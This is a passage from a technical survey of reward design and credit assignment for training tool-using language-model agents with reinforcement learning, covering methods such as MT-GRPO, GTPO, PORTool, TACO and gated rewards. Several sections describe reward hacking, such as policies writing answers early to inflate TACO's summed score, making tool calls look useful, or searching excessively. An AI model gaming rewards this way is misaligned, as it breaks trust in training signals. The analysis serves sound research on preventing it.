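| Model and method | Without retrieval bonus | With retrieval bonus |
|---|---|---|
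| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

Accuracy changed much only for the 3B model trained with PPO, where it fell on all seven datasets. The other differences are small enough to be due to chance, since each setting has only one score. In a further test on the 7B model trained with PPO, larger bonuses lowered accuracy more.

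The first premise of the argument Jin and colleagues draw from this is that retrieving relevant text makes a right answer more likely. Another experiment in the paper supports it. A 7B model that trained and answered with randomly chosen passages averaged 0.241, while one with the best search engine averaged 0.430.

They then reason that the outcome reward already teaches good queries, because good queries lead to right answers, which earn the reward. This holds when some of the rollouts succeed. When all of them fail, the outcome reward can't distinguish a rollout that found the evidence from one that found nothing. Huang and colleagues measured how often this matters in 768 groups of five rollouts. In 183 groups, every answer had an F1 score of zero, and answer match still differed between rollouts in 35 of those. In this sample, then, a retrieval signal could help in only about one failed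 group in five.

Jin and colleagues also suggest that the string match may restrict the agent's searches and pull it away from the behavior the outcome reward would reinforce. The accuracy scores can't confirm this. Another possible explanation is that they added the bonus to a rollout's total reward, which reinforces a wrong answer along with the search that earned the bonus.

Their conclusion is broader than their evidence. They tested one signal, which they added to the total reward of failed rollouts, and it didn't help. Other signals, or the same signal assigned differently, could still help.

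### Learning to search before learning to answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, examined how agents search after training on exact match alone. With a 3B model, 23.36% of rollouts made no search, repeated a query or contained an invalid search. These rollouts retrieved the reference answer 43% of the time and answered correctly 20% of the time, compared with 64% and 52% for the others. Hard questions could cause both the search faults and the wrong answers, so the difference may overstate the harm these faults do. Two thirds of the 3B model's failures to retrieve the answer occurred in rollouts with none of these faults.

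Their method, DeSA, separates training into two stages. In the search stage, a rollout earns a reward of 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in its retrieved text, regardless of its final answer. In the answer stage, the reward depends only on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference. For the 3B model, the share of faulty rollouts fell to 6.96%, and the share that retrieved the answer rose from 59.5% to 64.5%. Wang and colleagues report accuracy gains over outcome-only baselines of 8.0% for the 3B model and 5.6% for the 7B model. DeSA also outperformed training on both rewards at once.

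DeSA's signal is almost the same as the one Jin and colleagues used, so the signal alone can't explain why they got disappointing results. DeSA gives its retrieval reward equally to right and wrong answers, but by the end of training it no longer rewards wrong answers. It also started from instruction-tuned models, while Jin and colleagues tested the retrieval bonus on base models. The benefit of separate stages matches Dong and colleagues' finding that, with image tools, combining the tool and answer rewards did worse than rewarding answers alone.

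DeSA's simple search reward generally worked better than two more elaborate ones that Wang and colleagues tried. One added a penalty for faults such as repeated queries, and the other rewarded the share of retrieved documents that contained the answer.

### Giving the credit to the query

Huang and colleagues tested whether the same retrieval signal works better when only the search query receives the credit. In one version, they multiplied a rollout's retrieval progress by 0.25 and added it to the answer's F1 score, so every token shared the resulting advantage. In the other, the answer alone set the rollout's advantage, and each query's tokens received extra credit based on how much new evidence the search found compared with searches at the same step in other rollouts.

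Each run trained Qwen3-4B on the same 14,000 questions. The table shows average F1 over 3,197 questions from seven benchmarks. The model rewarded only for its answer scored 51.25.

| Signal | Credit to the whole rollout | Credit to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with prerequisites | 52.82 | 52.96 |

All six versions beat answer-only training. Crediting the query did better for every signal, though barely for coverage with prerequisites. The two ways of assigning credit differ in how strongly they change the policy, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of which tokens receive credit.

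In a control experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the amounts of credit the same but shuffled them among searches at the same step in different rollouts. The score fell from 54.34 to 52.22 for coverage and from 53.51 to 50.39 for answer match, which is below answer-only training. This is the paper's best evidence that credit should go to the search that earned it.

Each setting has only one score, so smaller differences are hard to interpret. The two coverage signals disagreed in only 310 of 7,680 training rollouts, yet the models trained on them with query credit differ by 1.4 points. Chance may explain much of that difference, as well as the gains from crediting the whole rollout, which are about the same size. The 3.1-point gain from coverage with query credit is more convincing, although the researchers also used these benchmarks to guide development.

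Huang and colleagues also test whether retrieval rewards help mainly when all the answers in a group score the same, which is one of the problems IGPO's abstract says it addresses. The score was 52.07 when they gave coverage credit only in tied groups and 54.02 when they gave it only in the other groups, close to the full method's 54.34. Each restriction also reduces the total credit, but the result suggests that a retrieval reward can be useful even when the outcome reward already separates the rollouts.

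Most of the improvement seems to come from finding more evidence. On 1,200 other questions, the agent trained with coverage and query credit retrieved 32.0% of the annotated evidence, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained only on answers. It made about the same number of searches (2.55 per question versus 2.45). When the two agents had retrieved the same share of the evidence, neither consistently answered better.

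### Information gain as a reward and as a guide

Information gain is a useful reward only if it tends to accompany correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found that successful rollouts accumulated much more gain than failed ones during IGPO training. *CIGPO* (2026), which also rewards information gain, reports a mean total of 4.06 for rollouts with an F1 score above 0.5 and 2.10 for those with wrong answers in a valid format. These totals are on a different scale from the probabilities in the worked example. *CIGPO* warns that high gains may simply reflect easier questions. Rollouts that broke the format still averaged 2.97, so an agent can collect useful evidence without producing a valid answer.

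IGPO's measure depends on the exact wording of the reference answer. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, measure the probability of its meaning instead. They sample several answers with the retrieved text and several without it. A second model groups answers that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The reward is

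log(probability of the correct group with the text) − log(probability without it).

These rewards don't cancel from one search to the next because each is measured against no retrieval. Suppose the correct group has a probability of 0.05 without retrieval, then 0.30 and 0.28 with the text from two successive searches. The searches earn 1.79 and 1.72, so the second earns nearly as much as the first although the probability fell.

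Hu and colleagues prove that gains add up for a different quantity, the reduction in uncertainty over all possible answers. They don't use that quantity as the reward because an agent could earn it by becoming certain of a wrong answer. They also reward exact match, and report average improvements of up to 5.4% over other retrieval methods.

Zhang and colleagues mostly keep information gain out of the reward. Their method, IGRPO, builds a tree of partial rollouts and uses the gain to choose which ones to continue. The chance of continuing a branch is proportional to

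exp(γ × (s + latest gain) / 2),

where γ here sets how strongly the choice favours promising branches. A branch that has just gone from 0.05 to 0.30 has a value of 0.275, and one that has gone from 0.05 to 0.06 has a value of 0.035. With γ = 5, the first is 3.3 times as likely to continue.

The reward for a rollout depends only on its answer if it gives one, and on the accumulated gain if it doesn't. This seems a safer use of an imperfect signal, because if a passage raises the probability of the right answer for a bad reason, IGRPO wastes some computation on that branch but usually doesn't reward the search. Zhang and colleagues report average accuracy 2.9% higher than the strongest baseline with a 3B model and 1.8% higher with a 7B model, at similar rollout budgets.

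### Accidental matches, eliminated candidates and known answers

Suppose the reference answer is "1797", the year of Mary Shelley's birth, and a search returns a passage about a battle in 1797. Answer match gives this search full reward. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions, which HotpotQA includes, because a plain substring test finds "no" inside "known". Evidence match gives no reward to the battle passage, but it also gives none to a good biography of Shelley that isn't among the annotated passages. Information gain should be close to zero if the policy ignores the irrelevant passage, but it may be positive because language models tend to repeat strings from their recent context.

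A useful search can also rule out a wrong answer without mentioning the right one. Suppose the policy gives one wrong candidate a probability of 0.5, the correct candidate 0.3 and all others 0.2 in total. If a passage eliminates the leading candidate and the policy rescales the remaining probabilities, the correct candidate's probability rises to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Information gain rewards the search with the increase of 0.3, while answer match gives it no reward. Evidence match also gives it no reward unless the annotations include the passage. But information gain gives no reward for an elimination that doesn't immediately make the right answer more likely, such as one that only shows the agent where to search next.

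*InfoPO* (2026), which trains agents that interact with users, offers a way to reward such a step. It compares the agent's next action with and without the latest feedback, and rewards the turn according to how much the feedback changed the action. This could credit a dead end that leads to a better query, but it could also credit misleading feedback, since a changed action isn't necessarily a better one. *InfoPO* therefore combines this reward with one for the outcome.

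If the policy already knows the answer, a search may raise the answer's probability only from 0.95 to 0.97. The information gain of 0.02 correctly reflects how little the search helped, whereas answer match would give it full reward. Such questions can be common; in the experiment with random passages, the 7B model still answered 49.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly. But normalisation can undo this advantage of information gain by making a difference of 0.01 between such searches count as much as a large one.

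Evidence match can also reward a search after the agent has found the answer. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the agent had to name the university where a historian taught. Its first search returned a passage that identified the historian and named Caltech. A second search found the annotated passage about his career, which raised coverage from 0.5 to 1 without changing the answer. The extra search is worthwhile if the designer wants the agent to confirm its answers, but coverage rewards it even if the designer doesn't want that.

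## Assigning credit to single turns

In their experiment, Huang and colleagues got better results from a retrieval reward when they credited only the search query than when they credited the whole rollout. The same choice arises for every other kind of turn, such as running code, looking up a record or writing the answer.

Suppose a policy is asked when the husband of Frankenstein's author was born. Its first search finds that the author is Mary Shelley. Its second search looks up her birth instead of her husband's, so it answers 1797 instead of 1792. If only one of the group's four rollouts is right, GRPO gives every token in this one an advantage of −0.58, which makes the good first search less likely along with the bad second one. If the correct rollout includes a pointless extra search, GRPO reinforces it as strongly as the searches that found the answer.

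These errors partly cancel over many rollouts, but tasks with more turns need more rollouts. Suppose an answer is right only if the first search is good and every later turn succeeds, and each later turn has an 80% chance of success. With one later turn, 80% of the rollouts with a good first search earn the reward. With nine, only 13% do, so most good first searches occur in failed rollouts.

Trajectory-level credit gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. Turn-level credit gives each turn its own advantage, so it needs a signal for each turn. The signal can come from a fixed rule, such as whether a search returned the reference answer, or from a judge model. It can also come from comparing different continuations of the same transcript, or from the policy's own predictions before and after the turn. The designer must then decide how to compute advantages from the signal, because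 adding the turn scores into one total per rollout brings back trajectory-level credit.

### MT-GRPO: adding turn advantages to the outcome advantage

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, a paper first released in May 2025, normalise the reward for each turn separately from the outcome reward. In their method, multi-turn GRPO (MT-GRPO), the advantage of turn k in a rollout with K turns is

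A_k = I_k + α × I_(k+1) + … + α^(K−1−k) × I_(K−1) + α^(K−k) × O.

Here I_k is the normalised reward for turn k, O is the normalised outcome reward, and α is a discount between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a turn's advantage is the sum of its own normalised reward, those of all later turns before the answer, and O. Rewards from earlier turns never count towards it.

Suppose two rollouts each search once and then answer. Rollout A finds the right passage but misreads it. Rollout B finds nothing useful but answers correctly from memory. A search earns 0.2 for running without error and another 0.5 if its results contain the answer. A correct answer earns 1. In a group of two, normalisation turns any difference in reward into +1 for the higher and −1 for the lower.

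| Method | A: search | A: answer | B: search | B: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome reward only | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, all rewards merged (0.7 and 1.2) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| MT-GRPO, α = 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| MT-GRPO, α = 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Merging the rewards changes nothing in this group. With α = 1, MT-GRPO no longer penalises A's good search but doesn't reinforce it either, because the bad outcome exactly cancels the search reward. With a smaller α, the search reward outweighs the bad outcome, so MT-GRPO reinforces the search.

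Wei and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA with a 7B model that could search Wikipedia once before answering. MT-GRPO reached an exact match of 0.501, compared with 0.335 for merged rewards and 0 for outcome rewards alone. The zero is weak evidence against outcome rewards in general, because that run had collapsed to below the untrained model's score of 0.047. Search-R1's released GRPO model, also trained on outcomes alone, averaged 0.351 on seven datasets in the same paper.

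The gap between MT-GRPO and merged rewards is more informative, and most of it seems to arise after the search. The search results contained the answer in about 79% of cases with MT-GRPO and 74% with merged rewards, a much smaller difference than in exact match. A likely reason is that merging also distorts the training of the answer turn by making its advantage depend on the quality of the search. MT-GRPO trains the answer turn on the outcome alone.

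The number of rollouts this method needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. To compare alternatives fairly, it samples G versions of every turn except the last from the same state, which takes G^(K−1) rollouts for a task with K turns. With G = 8, a two-turn task takes 8 rollouts and a four-turn task takes 512. All rollouts in a group must also have the same number of turns, even though some may need more searches than others.

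For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues use PPO instead. They attach each turn's reward to its last token and use PPO's value model to assign credit to the other tokens. A judge that sees the reference answer scores the search turns for format and useful results, and subtracts 0.1 for every search so far. Average exact match on seven datasets was 0.447, compared with 0.432 for Search-R1's released PPO model. Some of this gain may come from the judge's format score, since correct formatting rose from 89.5% to 99.9%. The difference was larger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box onto a target and can't pull it back. PPO solved 66% of the puzzles with turn rewards, 51% with merged rewards and 38% with outcome rewards alone.

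### GTPO: discounting the outcome turn by turn

Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, avoid the extra sampling. Their method, GTPO, gives each turn a return, which is its own reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns:

R_j = r_j + γ × r_(j+1) + γ² × r_(j+2) + …

They set γ to 0.9 and normalise over the turns of all rollouts pooled together, so rollouts can differ in length. A right answer gives a reward of 1 on the last turn, and a format error gives a penalty of 0.1 on the turn where it occurs.

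A correct rollout with three clean turns has returns of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. A format error in the second turn changes them to 0.72, 0.8 and 1. The last turn keeps its full return because the error came before it.

Discounting doesn't solve the problem in the Frankenstein example. If both searches are well formed and the answer is wrong, every turn has a return of 0. When this rollout is pooled with the clean correct one, each of its turns gets an advantage of −0.99, while the turns of the correct rollout get 0.79, 0.99 and 1.21. The method favours late turns over early ones, whether or not they contributed more.

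GTPO also gives failed rollouts partial credit for code that resembles the code in successful rollouts, adding at most 0.5 to the final reward. This credit doesn't show which turn failed.

With the full method, a 7B model averaged 51.26 on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.78 under GRPO. The ablation on two of those benchmarks suggests that turn-level credit may not explain the gain.

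| Version | MATH 500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.09 | 20.63 | 43.86 |
| Turn-level rewards | 72.15 | 20.21 | 46.18 |
| Turn-level rewards and discounting | 69.94 | 20.63 | 45.29 |
| Turn-level rewards, discounting and code similarity | 72.47 | 21.25 | 46.86 |

Turn-level rewards alone account for most of the improvement, and adding discounting lowered the average. But the turn-level version also changed the format rule: the GRPO baseline gives a right answer 0 if the rollout contains any format error, while the turn-level version subtracts only 0.1. Without discounting, all the turns in a clean rollout have the same return, so the two versions differ mainly in how they treat errors. The milder format penalty could explain much of the 2.3-point gain.

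Ding and colleagues also report that γ = 0.9 beats γ = 1 by 46.86 to 46.18. The scores for γ = 1 are identical to those in the table's second row, which also lacks the code-similarity reward. If both sets of scores come from the same run, the comparison changes both γ and that reward.

### PORTool and GiGPO: comparing what happens next

Outcomes can provide a turn-level signal if several rollouts make different choices in the same situation. PORTool sets this up by generating rollouts as a tree, in which they share their first steps and then branch. It then compares the branches by their outcomes.

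Suppose four rollouts share the search that identified Mary Shelley. Two then look up her husband's birth, and one of these misreads the result. The other two look up her own birth and fail. The successful rollout has an outcome of 1 and the other three have −1, so the normalised outcome advantages are 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the search for the husband's birth in one rollout and penalise it in the other.

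PORTool computes one advantage for each distinct step:

A = (average outcome advantage of the rollouts through the step) + w × (advantage over the other branches at the same fork).

The search for the husband gets an average of 0.58 and the search for Mary Shelley's own birth gets −0.58. At the fork, each branch takes the score of its best rollout, or the average if the branches tie. Without the discount and format terms, the branches score 1 and −1, and normalising doesn't change these values. The fork term therefore adds w to the better search and subtracts w from the worse one, while the shared first search gets 0.

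The best-rollout rule gives a good step a high score even if a later step spoils most of its rollouts, but a single lucky guess can also give a poor step a high score. Wu and colleagues found that the mixed rule did best, followed by always taking the best rollout and then always averaging.

On 535 real questions to a virtual assistant, PORTool was right 52.0% of the time with a 7B model, compared with 47.6% for GRPO with a format reward and 48.2% for the best baseline. It also used slightly fewer steps than either. With a 1.7B model, it was right 46.6% of the time, compared with 42.8% for GRPO with a format reward. In the ablation, the fork comparison alone worked much better than the outcome advantages alone, and combining them worked best. PORTool and the methods it was compared with all drew eight rollouts per question, so more rollouts can't explain the gain.

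Branching is easy when the tools only look things up. If the agent has already changed a booking, the trainer must copy the database at the fork, or one branch will inherit the other's changes.

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) searches ordinary rollouts for states that occur more than once, so it needs no deliberate branching or extra rollouts. If two rollouts reach the same page of a web shop, and one agent opens a product while the other starts a new search, GiGPO compares the two actions by the rewards that eventually followed. An action taken in a state that never recurs gets no such comparison. Wu and colleagues object that matching states is unreliable when tool outputs change, since two agents can receive different results for the same query. WebShop, a simulated shopping site, suits the method better. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) reports that a 1.5B model trained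 with GiGPO succeeded in 65.0% of WebShop tasks, compared with 56.8% for a version of GRPO with trajectory-level credit.

### TACO: the answer before and after the call

Another way to value a tool call is to compare the policy's answers before and after it. *TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that write code to crop or transform an image. It interrupts the rollout just before the code runs and makes the policy answer immediately, then does the same after the policy has seen the result and reasoned about it. Each answer scores 1 if right, −1 if wrong and 0 if missing. The value of the call is the second score minus the first.

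This value also determines which parts of the rollout receive the advantage from the final answer:

| Answer before the call | Answer after the call | Value | Where the final-answer advantage goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 | The whole rollout |
| Right | Wrong | −2 | The code and the reasoning after it |
| Right | Right | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Only the reasoning before the call |

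The third row stops the update from reinforcing a redundant call, and the fourth protects a reasonable attempt on a hard question. Unless the value is negative, the method also normalises it within the group and adds it, with a weight of 0.15, as a second training signal for the whole rollout. This second signal discourages a redundant call when other rollouts in the group made useful calls. If every call in the group was redundant, neither signal discourages them.

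A simpler version rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference. The policy could raise both scores by writing its answer early in its reasoning. Training reward rose fastest at first but ended below that of ordinary GRPO. Rewarding the difference removes this incentive, but a policy can still make a tool call look useful by committing to a wrong answer beforehand.

The full method averaged 72.0% on five image benchmarks, compared with 70.0% when every token received the final-answer advantage and 67.5% with the summed scores. These results support both parts of the method for image tasks. When there are several calls, however, the second answer comes only after the last call, so the value applies to all the calls together. If one crop helped and two were useless, all three get the same credit, which is a smaller version of the problem in the Frankenstein example.

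### Per-turn rewards that lowered performance

A turn-level method can also do harm if its signal is wrong. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained agents on τ-bench's airline tasks, with up to 40 turns per conversation, and tested them on τ²-bench. They summed advantages as in MT-GRPO, but compared turns at the same position in different rollouts rather than turns sampled from the same state.

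Their first per-turn rewards looked reasonable but made agents perform worse than untrained ones. A call that matched the reference received 1, a partial match at least 0.5, a lookup 0.3, any other change to the database 0.1, and an error −0.1.

| Training | Qwen3.5-4B, success (%) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 58.0 |
| Outcome reward only | 64.6 | 68.0 |
| First per-turn rewards | 57.3 | 54.0 |
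| Calibrated per-turn rewards | 66.7 | 69.5 |

To calibrate the rewards, the researchers classified the turns in 5,952 rollouts and measured how strongly each kind correlated with success. Exact matches were far more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones, while lookups were equally common in each. They cut the reward for lookups to 0 and changed the reward for unmatched database changes from 0.1 to −0.1. They then checked whether the resulting advantages had the intended sign. Under the first rewards, a lookup in a failed rollout got about +0.05 from its own reward and −0.87 from the outcome, so the update discouraged a turn they had meant to encourage. Their final method therefore gives the separate outcome advantage a weight of only 0.3 and adds it to GTPO-style discounted returns.

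By the paper's own analysis, this conflict between turn rewards and advantages explains only 5% of the larger model's 14-point loss, although the abstract gives it as the cause. Another 25% comes from spreading the update over uninformative turns, and 70% from the learning rate, which was three times as high in the outcome-only run. On that estimate, the per-turn rewards themselves caused about 4 points of the loss.

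Another pair of runs suggests that training settings matter a lot. An outcome-only run of the larger model with ordinary GRPO scored 54.0% after 480 steps, while the outcome-only run in the table used MT-GRPO and scored 68.0% after 60 steps. Without turn rewards, MT-GRPO's undiscounted formula reduces to GRPO's, so the credit rule is unlikely to explain the difference.

It is also unclear whether calibrated turn rewards beat a plain outcome reward. The test had 200 conversations, so the larger model's 1.5-point gain amounts to three conversations. The 4B model's 66.7% is the top of a range that starts at 59.1%.

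Another weakness of calibration by correlation is that it gives no reward to a lookup that every rollout needs, because the lookup appears in successes and failures alike. This does no harm while the policy makes the lookup reliably, but a policy that doesn't won't learn to do so from this reward.

### When failed rollouts contain more calls

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* examines the opposite problem, in which trajectory-level credit penalises tool calls as a group. The method it studies is also called MT-GRPO, but it copies the final reward to every turn, so all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. A 3B model trained on mathematics with a code tool improved at first but then fell below a model trained without tools. It called the tool about as often as before, but fewer of its calls ran successfully.

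The explanation starts with retries. When code crashes, the model tends to call the tool again, and failed rollouts contain more of these retries. Suppose a correct rollout has one call and an answer, while a wrong one has three calls and an answer. Each call is 50 tokens long. Averaged over the six turns, the reward is 0.33, and the advantages are 1.41 for the correct rollout and −0.71 for the wrong one. Over all the call tokens they add up to

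50 × 1.41 − 150 × 0.71 ≈ −35.

The paper proves that this total is negative exactly when wrong rollouts contain more call tokens per turn than right ones (here 37.5 against 25), so it can be negative even if most rollouts are right. A retry that fixes the crash also gets −0.71 if the policy later makes an unrelated mistake.

A negative total doesn't prove that the average update discourages calling. After a crash, every action has a poor chance of success, so nearly all of them get negative advantages, and the best one should still be penalized least. But eight rollouts per question seldom cover all the alternatives. Lowering the probability of the sampled calls raises the probability of unsampled outputs, including broken calls, which would fit the observed fall in successful execution.

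The proposed remedy, TACA, has three parts. If the average advantage of the call tokens for a question is negative, it adds the same amount to each token's advantage to bring the average up to zero. In the example, this adds 0.18, so calls in the wrong rollout get −0.53. It also compares the average reward of rollouts with and without tools, and uses the result to adjust the credit given to the tokens that open a call or an answer. Finally, it trains the policy to imitate calls from earlier successful rollouts.

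TACA raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 28.6% to 33.2% for a 1.5B model and from 39.9% to 43.5% for a 3B model. Removing any one part of the method lowered the 1.5B model's accuracy by 2.7 to 3.0 points, so imitation contributed about as much as either correction to the advantages. None of the parts identifies which tool call was useful, so the experiment supports protecting calls as a group more than crediting single turns.

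### How strong is the case against trajectory-level credit?

Trajectory-level credit uses only the outcome, which is what the designer cares about, so faulty turn scores can't distort it. It also needs no judge, branching or copied databases. Wei and colleagues show the risk of per-turn rewards with a version of PPO that split each rollout into separate training examples, one per turn. It averaged 0.293 with per-turn rewards, compared with 0.335 with outcome rewards alone. The agents often earned high turn rewards but still answered wrongly.

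Wu and colleagues argue that trajectory-level credit can do worse than learn slowly. They prove that GRPO can make a step less likely even if no rollout can succeed without it. Let p be the share of rollouts that contain the step and c the share of those that succeed. If each kind of rollout has a fixed length, the step loses probability when

(1 − pc) / L_right < p × ((1 − c) / L_wrong − 1 / L_without),

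where L_right and L_wrong are the lengths of right and wrong rollouts with the step, and L_without is the length of those that lack it. With p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, this happens if wrong rollouts with the step have 300 tokens and all others have 1,000. The left side is then 0.0008 and the right side 0.0015.

The cause is GRPO's division by rollout length, which gives each token in a short rollout more weight. If all rollouts have the same length, the condition becomes 1 < 0, which is false, and the necessary step gains probability on average. The theorem is a good reason to check how the training code weights long and short rollouts, but it doesn't show that trajectory-level credit fails in general.

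There is little direct evidence that an outcome reward alone fails on long tasks. The noise does grow with the number of turns, as the example with nine later turns illustrates. But GTPO's rollouts had at most three turns, Wei and colleagues' search agents had four, and PORTool and TACA had at most six. In the airline conversations, which could run to 40 turns, an outcome reward alone did about as well as calibrated turn rewards.

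PORTool and GiGPO offer better evidence that turn-level credit helps on short tasks. Both take their main signal from final outcomes, so a mistaken idea of what makes a good turn is less likely to affect training. GiGPO takes less compute to try where states recur exactly, as on a shopping site. Where states don't recur, the alternative is branching, which requires an environment that the trainer can save and restore.

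## Adding, weighting and gating several rewards

Many of the methods described so far use several rewards, such as separate ones for the answer, format and tool calls. The designer has to combine them before the update, and how they do so determines whether good tool use can make up for a wrong answer.

### Four rules applied to the same rollouts

There are four common ways to combine rewards:

- A weighted sum multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results.
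- A gate pays the extra rewards only if the answer is correct.
- A priority order compares rollouts on the most important reward and uses the others only to break ties.
- A schedule is a weighted sum whose weights change during training.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and a second score between 0 and 1 measures tool use.

| Rollout | Tool score | Sum, tool weight 1.5 | Sum, tool weight 0.5 | Gate, tool weight 0.5 | Priority order |
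|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer after a good search | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1st |
| Right answer from memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2nd |
| Wrong answer after an excellent search | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3rd |
| Wrong answer from memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4th |

Every rule ranks the rollout with a good search and a right answer first, but the rules disagree about how to rank the next two. With a tool weight of 1.5, the sum ranks the rollout with an excellent search and a wrong answer above the one that answers correctly from memory. GRPO gives these two rollouts advantages of 0.41 and −0.22, so the update reinforces the wrong answer and discourages the right one. Three extra rewards worth 0.5 each add up to the same amount, so this can happen even when no single weight is large.

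With a tool weight of 0.5, the right answer from memory ranks second. A schedule that lowers the weight from 1.5 to 0.5 therefore reverses the order of the two rollouts partway through training. The gate gives both wrong answers a reward of 0, while the priority order still ranks the one with the better search higher.

If answers are either right or wrong, a weighted sum ranks every right answer above every wrong one as long as the other rewards add up to less than the reward for a right answer. PORTool's limit on its format reward has this effect. If the answer reward is an F1 score, two answers may differ by only 0.01, so no fixed weight can guarantee that the better answer ranks higher. The designer then has to rank the rollouts explicitly.

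### What a gate prevents and what it costs

The argument for a gate is that it withholds the extra rewards from any rollout with a wrong answer. Under a sum or a priority order, such a rollout can still earn them, and a small weight limits the harm only in groups that contain a right answer. When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO magnifies even a tiny difference in the extra rewards, so the policy learns to produce the wrong rollouts that score highest on them. With a gate, every rollout in such a group earns 0, so the group produces no update.

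The missing update is also the gate's main drawback. If a policy answers 5% of questions correctly, 66% of groups of eight contain no right answer, and the policy learns nothing from those groups under a gated reward. The gate also weakens the incentive for good tool use in general. At a 5% success rate, a gated bonus of 0.5 adds only 0.025 to the average reward of a policy that always uses tools well, unless the better tool use also produces more right answers.

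The phone-agent method ADMIRE did well with a base reward that only failed rollouts could earn, which is almost the opposite of a gate. But its milestones came from successful rollouts, so an agent that reached one had usually made progress on the task. A gate is more useful when the policy can earn an extra reward without getting closer to a right answer.

### A judge that searched too little or too much

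Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, tested this with a 7B model that judges which of two long answers is better. The model can search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature for evidence. They trained it on 27,000 pairs of answers from the same language model, which had seen a reference document when it wrote the better answer but not when it wrote the other. The reward is

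verdict reward + 0.5 × tool reward, if the verdict is right, and 0 otherwise.

A right verdict earns 1, and choosing the right tool earns another 0.5.

When the researchers rewarded only the verdict, the model avoided its tools and its performance dropped noticeably. When they added the tool reward without the gate, the model searched excessively in training and evaluation. The gated version avoided both problems. Doubling the tool weight from 0.5 to 1 made no statistically significant difference, with average accuracies of 86.90% and 89.60% for the two weights.

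The paper gives no accuracy for the ungated version, so the experiment shows that the gate prevented excessive searching but not that it improved verdicts. The ungated reward also had a stated range of −0.5 to 1.5, which suggests the scale of the tool reward changed along with the gate.

Gating also loses unusually little training signal on this task. A model that picks at random gets half of its verdicts right, so all five rollouts in a group would be wrong only 3% of the time. A search agent facing hard questions would lose far more.

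### Gating a reward for plans that the policy writes

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4B model to find and call tools from a simulated library of 50,011. Before making calls, the model writes a plan that lists the tools it will use, the dependencies between calls, and the order of the calls. A phase reward checks this plan against a graph of known tool dependencies and checks whether the calls follow the plan.

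This reward covers only the tools the policy chose to list, so a plan that names two of the three tools a task needs can be perfectly consistent and still fail. The researchers therefore multiply the phase reward by the answer reward, which they limit to between 0 and 1.

The table shows success rates in per cent for the full reward and for versions with one component removed.

| Version | ToolBench | API-Bank | Turns per task |
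|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 49.66 | 24.00 | 3.76 |
| Phase reward without its gate | 40.56 | 20.00 | 3.43 |
| No phase reward | 44.56 | 18.00 | 3.52 |
| No reward for format and plan structure | 44.21 | 14.00 | 3.84 |

On ToolBench, the phase reward raised success by about five points when gated and lowered it by four points when ungated. This is the most direct evidence for gating, because it compares the gated reward, the same reward ungated, and no phase reward. On API-Bank, which has only 50 tasks, the results for the ungated reward and no phase reward differ by a single task. ToolBench is larger, but the paper's main results weight three sets of tasks equally, and the smallest has 61. If the ablation does the same, a few tasks could account for much of a four-point difference.

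ParaAgent gates only the phase reward, the one reward that the policy could otherwise earn by writing an easier plan. A rollout with a wrong answer can still earn reward for correct format and for finding and calling the reference tools, so a group of failed rollouts can still produce an update.

### How right an answer must be to open the gate

A gate needs a rule for what counts as correct. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, trained a 7B model to search and run code with a reward in three tiers:

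- −1 if the format is wrong
- 0 if the format is right but the answer has an F1 score of 0
- F1 + α × process score if the F1 score is above 0

The process score comes from a separate reward model. The researchers trained it on pairs of rollouts, a poor one and a version of it that another language model had repaired. A rollout counted as high quality only if it had the right answer and a good combined score for being short, avoiding repetition and avoiding words such as "maybe".

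The paper describes the process score as active only for correct predictions, but any overlap with the reference activates it. "Michelle Obama" has an F1 of 0.5 against "Barack Obama", so it can earn the full process score. Adding the process score can even rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose α is 0.5, one answer has an F1 of 0.2 and a process score of 0.8, and another has an F1 of 0.5 and a process score of 0. The first earns 0.6 and the second 0.5. Multiplying the process score by F1, as ParaAgent does with its own answer reward, would give them 0.28 and 0.5.

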